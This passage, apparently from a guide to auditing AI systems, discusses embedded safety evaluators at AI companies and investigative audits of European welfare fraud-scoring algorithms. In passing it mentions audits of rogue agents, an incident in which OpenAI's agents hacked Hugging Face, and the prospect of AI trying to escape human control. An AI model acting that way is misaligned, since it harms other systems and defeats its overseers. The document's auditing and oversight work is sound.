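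METR could see Anthropic's internal figures on training compute, which is deeper access than most auditors get. But a company that shares a lot of data can still choose what to leave out. An audit that had to withstand deception would therefore also need to establish that no training run was missing from the figures, for example by comparing them with independent records of how the company's chips were used.

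The levels describe confidence in the result rather than the safety of the company. An audit at a high level could find, with great confidence, that a company's safeguards are poor. Readers of a press release therefore need both the level and the result to know what the auditors concluded and how much they had to take on trust.

### Arguments for and against embedding

The main argument for embedded evaluators is that important uses of AI now begin before a product is released. Employees may use a model for months to help build its successor, and the public may never see the earlier model. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the acceleration report, that adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Brinsa reports that adding these models also made a lasting change in the trend look more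 likely than a single jump.

Embedding also lets evaluators ask follow-up questions, which matters because a company's staff may not volunteer information, as happened in Meta's 2020 election studies. An evaluator who attends meetings and reads internal discussions is more likely to learn which questions to ask.

All of these arrangements depend on the company's goodwill. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. Public promises give companies some reason to continue, since ending an engagement would attract attention. METR, for example, reported the check that Anthropic dropped. But such disclosure works only if the company cannot withdraw without the public finding out. A legal duty to admit auditors, such as the one in Illinois, would be more reliable.

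Companies also choose their assessors and may prefer friendly ones. Critics cited by IT之家 point to conflicts of interest in the wider auditing industry and want stronger government regulation. These agreements also raise concerns. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which turned it down. A member of METR's acceleration team declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague who had no such conflict.

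Public criticism does not always lead a company to restrict an auditor's access. METR publicly criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and Anthropic still gave it deeper access later that year. METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, and its *Updates* mention about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so it does not need Anthropic's fees.

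This shows that one chosen assessor can be critical, but not that companies will keep choosing critical ones. Anthropic accepts that paying an evaluator is not ideal. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company would prefer pooled or government funding. The company would then no longer pay the evaluator directly, but it could still choose whom to admit unless someone else made the appointments.

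The hardest objection to answer is that the public cannot check the conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, whose evidence is also mostly secret. But unlike METR, bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers.

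Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. (Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.) A financial auditor can keep a client's ledgers confidential because other accountants broadly agree on how to read them. Without such agreement, AI researchers need to see the evidence to work out which methods are sound.

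A partial remedy is to let more people see the full evidence without publishing it. A second evaluator could review the unredacted report and state whether it supports the conclusions. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has stressed the need for repeatable tests and expertise as well as access. If evaluators publish a test that outsiders can run on released models, they let outsiders check the method, though not every result.

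Embedded audits have also concentrated on catastrophic risks. METR's three engagements concerned rogue agents, a hacking incident and faster AI research, and OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None of METR's engagements was designed to test whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to poorer users or whether a hiring tool built on it rejects older applicants.

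This division of labour is defensible because outsiders can study many everyday harms through queries, donated data and employers' records, but cannot observe a company's internal agents. Inside access would help with everyday harms too, since complaint records, usage logs and abandoned plans for fixes could show how many people a fault affected and when the company knew. If companies spend their whole evaluation budget on catastrophic risks, no one will examine those records.

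### Terms to settle before starting

An evaluator has the most bargaining power before the company can announce the partnership. These terms should be in the written agreement:

| Term | What to agree |
|---|---|
| Scope | The questions, and a right to disclose any part that the company drops |
| Access | A list of models, records and staff, with a public count of refused requests |
| Use of models | Whether evaluators can test unreleased models themselves or only read the company's scores |
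| Time | The number of working days, starting when the access works |
| Interviews | Who chooses the interviewees, how to protect them, and when their accounts can appear in the report |
| Withdrawal | No silent exit, and a public statement if either side leaves early |
| Redactions | Permitted reasons, a deadline, and a right to describe what the company removed and how it affects each conclusion |
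| Publication | No company veto, and a short period for the company to correct errors |
| Money and jobs | Who pays, and rules on shares, free services and job offers |
| Security | Which devices evaluators use, who can see what, and how they report a leak |
| Urgent dangers | Whom evaluators can tell, and how soon, if they find a serious risk |
| Second reader | Which regulator or other evaluator can see the unredacted report |

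Security deserves as much attention as publication, because an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained no sensitive information. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts the most sensitive details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename.

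If a company will not accept all these terms, the evaluator should prioritize the right to disclose dropped questions, refused requests and redactions. A report based on incomplete evidence can still be useful, but only if readers can find out what is missing.

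## Combining the evidence and reporting its limits

An auditor seldom has access to a system's code, its results and the people around it all at once, so most audits have to combine partial evidence. European welfare systems make a useful comparison. Several authorities use software to score benefit claimants for the risk of fraud or error, then send high scorers to investigators who may demand bank statements or visit their homes. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, audited four of these systems with partners such as Le Monde and WIRED. Its *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. The authorities' responses ranged from refusal to close cooperation.

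| | Sweden | France | Rotterdam | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Results of 6,129 investigations, from an oversight body | Code of two earlier models, and national totals | Code, trained model, and training data without fraud labels | Code, models and documents, plus totals that the city calculated |
| Technical tests | Six measures of fairness | Scores for invented profiles | Rescoring real records with changed characteristics | Error rates by group, in tests and in a live pilot |
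| Interviews and fieldwork | Parents and confidential sources | Claimants, lawyers, insiders and officials | More than a dozen people who had gone through investigations | Officials, critics and welfare recipients |
| Main finding | The model selected women at 1.5 times the rate of men | A disabled worker scored 0.66 on average, a family with a stable income 0.33 | Poor Dutch made a person 2.2 times as likely to get a high-risk score | A correction removed the nationality gap, but the pilot reversed it |
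| Authority's reply | Selection is no disadvantage, because a person decides | The variables have a statistical basis and no discriminatory intent | It accepted the findings | It ended the project |
| Open question | Why did the model select more women? | Do the groups with high scores make more mistakes? | Were the high scores accurate? | Why did the bias reverse? |

### Results without a model

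Sweden's Social Insurance Agency refused nearly every request from the reporters for three years. It even said that figures it had already published in its annual reports were confidential. The reporters finally got data from ISF, an independent body that supervises the agency and had criticised the model in 2018. The data covered people who had claimed compensation in 2017 for staying at home with a sick child. The model had selected 5,082 of them for investigation, and the agency had selected another 1,047 at random.

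Each record showed whether the investigation found a mistake. The randomly selected cases were essential because they showed how often each group made mistakes when the model did not influence selection. Lighthouse Reports also used them to estimate the make-up of all 977,730 applicants. The table gives three of its comparisons as ratios, so 1.5 means women were 1.5 times as likely as men to be in that position.

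| Groups compared | Selection by the model | Selection despite making no mistake | Share of selections that uncovered a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women to men | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign to Swedish background | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree to degree | 3.3 | More than 3 | 1.19 |
| Below to above median income | 3.0 | More than 3 | 1.09 |

The finding about women is the strongest, because they did worse on all three measures. The model selected people with a foreign background far more often, but it was also right about them more often. An agency could cite that in its defence, much as the developer of COMPAS did.

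The model would have passed the agency's own fairness test. A group fails the first step only if its share of the model's selections is double or half its share of the random sample, or differs from it by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so their share of selections could fall to 22%, or about 3.5 women for every man, before they failed this step.

The agency did not dispute the reporters' calculations, but argued that selection does no harm because a human investigator makes the final decision. Against this defence, Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* describes harms found through fieldwork that the statistics could not show, including delayed payments and parents who could not afford basic essentials.

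Sweden's data protection authority began an inspection in June 2025, and the welfare agency stopped using the system during the inspection. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency wanted to assess whether the system complied with the EU's AI Act. The data protection authority closed the case that November because the system was no longer in use, so the suspension is not an official finding of discrimination.

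### Models without results

CNAF, the family branch of the French welfare system, scores more than 13 million households. Two campaign groups, La Quadrature du Net and Changer de Cap, persuaded France's commission on access to public documents that CNAF should release the code of earlier models. Le Monde also obtained code, including a copy of the newer model with most variable names hidden.

The models give each characteristic of a household a weight, add the weights to get a raw score r, and convert r to a risk between 0 and 1:

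risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−r))

Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France’s Mass Profiling Machine* uses a risk of 0.6 as an approximate cut-off, because 89% of the people flagged scored at least that high. A household with a risk of 0.52 has a raw score of about 0.08, and a risk of 0.6 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.41, so any change that adds 0.33 to the household's raw score is enough to put it at risk of an investigation. Letting three months pass since its last email to CNAF could raise the score enough, although it would fall again after five months.

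The averages for the invented profiles need to be read with care because the reporters averaged the risk over the whole range between each profile's lowest and highest raw scores, as if every score in between were equally likely. In real people, some characteristics tend to occur together. For example, having a teenage child raises the score, but parents of teenagers are usually over 34, and being over 34 lowers it. The profiles show which characteristics raise the model's risk score, but not how many disabled workers it flags.

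Reading the code also revealed a possible mechanism that the results alone would not have shown. The model has no variable for single mothers, but it counts the total months that the heads of a household worked in a year. La Quadrature du Net's *Scoring of welfare beneficiaries* points out that a couple can reach 24 months and a single parent only 12.

CNAF's totals show that 35% of the households flagged since 2019 had to repay money. In random checks in 2016 and 2017, about 15% of claimants owed money. The model therefore probably finds overpayments more often than random selection would, but without a breakdown by group, nobody outside CNAF could tell whether it wrongly flagged some groups more often than others.

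CNAF told the reporters that its variables had a statistical basis but supplied no evidence, and its director confirmed that it had never audited a model for bias. Critics also asked why the model looks for overpayments when errors can cause underpayments too. CNAF (2025) told its ethics committee that claimants or local offices eventually correct 90% of underpayments but only 40% of overpayments.

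CNAF's statisticians later studied bias by comparing claimants with the top 5% of scores in 2024 with all claimants. They found that recipients of several benefits were over-represented in that group. Fifteen organisations that had already taken CNAF to court submitted the study as evidence. According to their filing, La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), CNAF answered that its own study was not reliable or significant.

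The plaintiffs replied that score-based checks reach about 1.9% of households, nearly all of them within that top 5%, so the over-representation almost certainly extends to the people CNAF checks. This is likely but unproven, because a group could make up 30% of the top 5% and still be rare in the top 1.9%. CNAF could settle this by repeating the comparison on the households it checked.

By January 2026, the case had the backing of 25 organisations, and La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing that spring (*CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm*, 2026). CNAF had by then introduced a new model and published its code. CNAF says it excluded the most sensitive variables, but according to the plaintiffs, the internal study had found similar over-representation in the new model.

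Rotterdam gave reporters more, providing the source code, the trained model and the city's data science handbook after nearly two years of requests and negotiation. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent bar charts instead, but the web page containing the charts also contained the underlying records. The reporters moved the file to secure storage, consulted privacy experts and lawyers, and decided to use the data and delete them after publication.

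With the model and the records, Lighthouse Reports could run a matched-query test on thousands of realistic people. When the reporters scored everyone once as a man and once as a woman, the female versions were 1.25 times as likely to exceed the high-risk threshold. In the real records, parents were over-represented among high scorers by a factor of nearly 1.7. When the reporters changed only parenthood, giving each person one child, the factor was 1.09, so most of the difference came from characteristics related to parenthood.

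The reporters did not have the labels recording who had broken the rules, so they could not check whether high scores were accurate. The training data were also unrepresentative. Age influenced the score more than anything else, but the data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. Rotterdam, which had put the model on hold in mid-2021, accepted the findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions.

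### Results the city calculated

Amsterdam was building a system called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. The city immediately answered reporters' records request with code and documents, but privacy law prevented it from sharing individual results. So the reporters wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city returned totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind, to Lighthouse Reports' knowledge.

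The totals made it possible to compare several standards of fairness. These are the figures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
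| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests the opposite. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then gave some training examples more weight and others less, which nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities. But the correction widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined.

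In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was barely better at finding the right ones. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The city ended the project that November, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 on consultants.

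Some of the reversal may have been due to chance. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 20% of women and 16.4% of men. The 95% interval for the gap would run from about −0.2 to 7.4 percentage points. A different mix of applicants could also have contributed, and the totals are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the city could have supplied false numbers. It saw no sign of this, and the results largely matched confidential internal reports. It was more concerned that the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. An auditor who relies on remote analysis should ask the authority to save the exact data and code before the first test.

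### Letting tests and interviews guide each other

Auditors can use interviews to decide what to test. Rotterdam's model had 315 inputs, too many to try in every combination, so the reporters based their profiles partly on interviews with people who had gone through fraud investigations. One profile was a single mother in financial difficulty, and another was a migrant man in shared housing who spoke little Dutch. The reporters then combined the two, giving everyone in the data the characteristics of a migrant mother. More than 26% exceeded the high-risk threshold, over five times the share for a single Dutch man.

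That figure compares two extremes, because the reporters combined characteristics they already knew raised the score. Interviews with people the system had never flagged would have suggested more ordinary profiles for comparison.

An interview may also suggest a test that auditors cannot run with the data they have. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to Amsterdam, warned that a model corrected for nationality might still treat migrant women unfairly. The city's totals covered only one characteristic at a time, so the reporters could not check this. Auditors should therefore do some interviews before they agree on what data to request.

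Technical results can in turn help an auditor choose whom to interview. In Rotterdam, the reporters and a local newspaper, Vers Beton, traced people whom the algorithm had flagged. They met Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two, who described how repeated investigations had damaged her health although she had done nothing wrong. Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition* describes a single mother in France who typed her own details into a prototype of the algorithm and watched her score rise.

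A more systematic auditor would interview people from four groups: those the system flagged correctly, those it flagged wrongly, those it did not flag whose claims contained a mistake, and those it did not flag whose claims contained none. The authority could forward the invitations so that the auditor never saw the names of people who declined.

When the two kinds of evidence disagree, the auditor should report the disagreement and look for its cause. Rotterdam's code included a script that checked whether the model over-selected people by gender, age, district or relationship status. An auditor with only the code might have praised the city for testing its model. But the handbook did not mention the script, and the city confirmed that it had not used the script. This mismatch is a finding about the city's oversight that neither the code nor the interviews alone would have revealed.

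Both sides of a disagreement can be right when they address different questions. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, called for an end to the city's welfare AI experiment in March 2022. It argued that checking everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city's later tests suggested that the corrected model spread wrong flags evenly between nationalities. These tests did not address the council's objection to scoring applicants at all, and a report that called the evidence "mixed" would have hidden that.

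### What a report should disclose

Diakopoulos recommends that auditors state which questions they asked and did not ask, which thresholds they used, and how their data fall short. This makes the findings harder for the audited organisation to dispute. The choice of threshold can change results substantially. Sweden's agency classed mistaken applications as intentional fraud if they had two or more wrongly paid days, which covered nearly a quarter of them. A threshold of four days would have covered about 6%.

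A report should list the access the auditor requested but did not get. Goyal and colleagues point out, for example, that the outside team investigating how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. A reader who knew only that the team had spent six days at OpenAI might assume it had tested that model.

Auditors can easily misidentify which version of a system they are examining. Lighthouse Reports says that CNAF used its second model from 2014 to 2020, while La Quadrature du Net says 2014 to 2018. For Amsterdam's pilot, Lighthouse Reports gives June to August 2023, while the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register gives April to July. An auditor can avoid such confusion by recording each file's date, when the authority used it, and its checksum (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file).

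Readers also need to know who paid for an audit and what stake the auditor has in the result. La Quadrature du Net, for example, analysed CNAF's code and is now suing CNAF over it. The lawsuit does not make the analysis wrong, and the group published the code, the weights and its assumptions so that others could check them. But an auditor in this position should disclose the lawsuit before readers learn of it elsewhere.

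If the provider redacted anything, auditors should report how much and whether it could change the conclusion. CNAF replaced most variable names in its newer model with labels such as "variable_1" and left ten readable. Even after listing those ten, an auditor could not have ruled out that a hidden variable was a protected characteristic.

A null result needs a statement of what the test could have missed. Lighthouse Reports found in the Swedish random sample that women did not make more mistakes than men. That sample had about 587 women and 460 men. If a fifth of each group made mistakes, the margin of error on the difference is

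1.96 × √[0.2 × 0.8 × (1/587 + 1/460)] ≈ 0.049

or about five percentage points. The true rates could therefore be 22% for women and 18% for men. Even then, women would make mistakes at only 1.2 times the rate of men, while the model selected them at 1.5 times the rate. The finding survives, but readers need the margin to judge that for themselves.

### Audit cards

A standard form would make these disclosures easier to find and compare. Staufer and colleagues have proposed "audit cards" to standardise how evaluators report their work, including the level and type of access they had. For the Swedish audit, a card built on the same idea might look like this:

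| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Auditors | Lighthouse Reports and Svenska Dagbladet, with reviews by eight academics |
| Question | Did the model select some groups more often, or wrongly select them more often? |
| System | The risk model for temporary parental allowance, as the agency used it in 2017 |
| Access obtained | 6,129 investigation results from ISF, with one personal characteristic at a time |
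| Access refused | Code, input variables, newer data and the agency's own fairness results |
| Method | Six fairness measures, with 10,000 random resamples of the data to test for chance |
| Not tested | Causes of the disparities, combinations of characteristics, and later versions |
| Agency's reply | A human investigator always makes the final decision |

The card should also name the funders. It cannot replace the full report, because readers still need the calculations to judge whether the auditors used their access well. Its main value is that readers can easily spot an empty row, whereas they may not notice when a long report omits a fact.

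### Wording that matches the evidence

Even careful auditors and journalists sometimes claim too much in a summary. The Pulitzer Center's article says the 2023 investigation forced Rotterdam to suspend its system, but the city had suspended it two years earlier. One of Lighthouse Reports' own summaries says the algorithm flagged all of the more than 6,000 people in the Swedish data, but the agency had chosen 1,047 of them at random.

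An expert's verdict can also go further than the figures support. An AI ethicist who reviewed Rotterdam's performance chart called the model "essentially random guessing", but the city's own evaluation found it 50% better than random selection. If random checks find a violation in 21% of cases, the model would find one in about 32% of the cases it selects. That is poor for a system that can trigger a home visit, but better than guessing.

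The table gives similar examples for each kind of access. The first two use the invented CV-screening tool, and the others use the welfare audits.

| Access | Claims too much | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | "The tool does not discriminate against women." | "Changing the name made no measurable difference in 306 pairs of CVs. The test could have missed a gap of less than five percentage points." |
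| Grey-box | "The vendor programmed the tool to punish career breaks." | "Adding a 12-month break lowered the score by six points on average. The scores do not show whether a written rule or a learned pattern caused this." |
| White-box, without results | "The model falsely accuses people who speak poor Dutch." | "Changing the language variables from good to poor Dutch made a high-risk score 2.2 times as likely. The auditors could not check how many of those scores were wrong." |
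| Outside-the-box: code and documents | "Rotterdam tests its model for bias." | "The code includes a bias test. The city confirmed that it had not used it." |
| Outside-the-box: results only | "The model marks women down for their sex." | "In 2017 the model selected women at 1.5 times the rate of men. The data do not show which inputs caused this." |
| Remote analysis | "The city removed the bias." | "By the city's calculations, the correction nearly closed the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western nationalities in past applications. The gap for full-time parents grew." |
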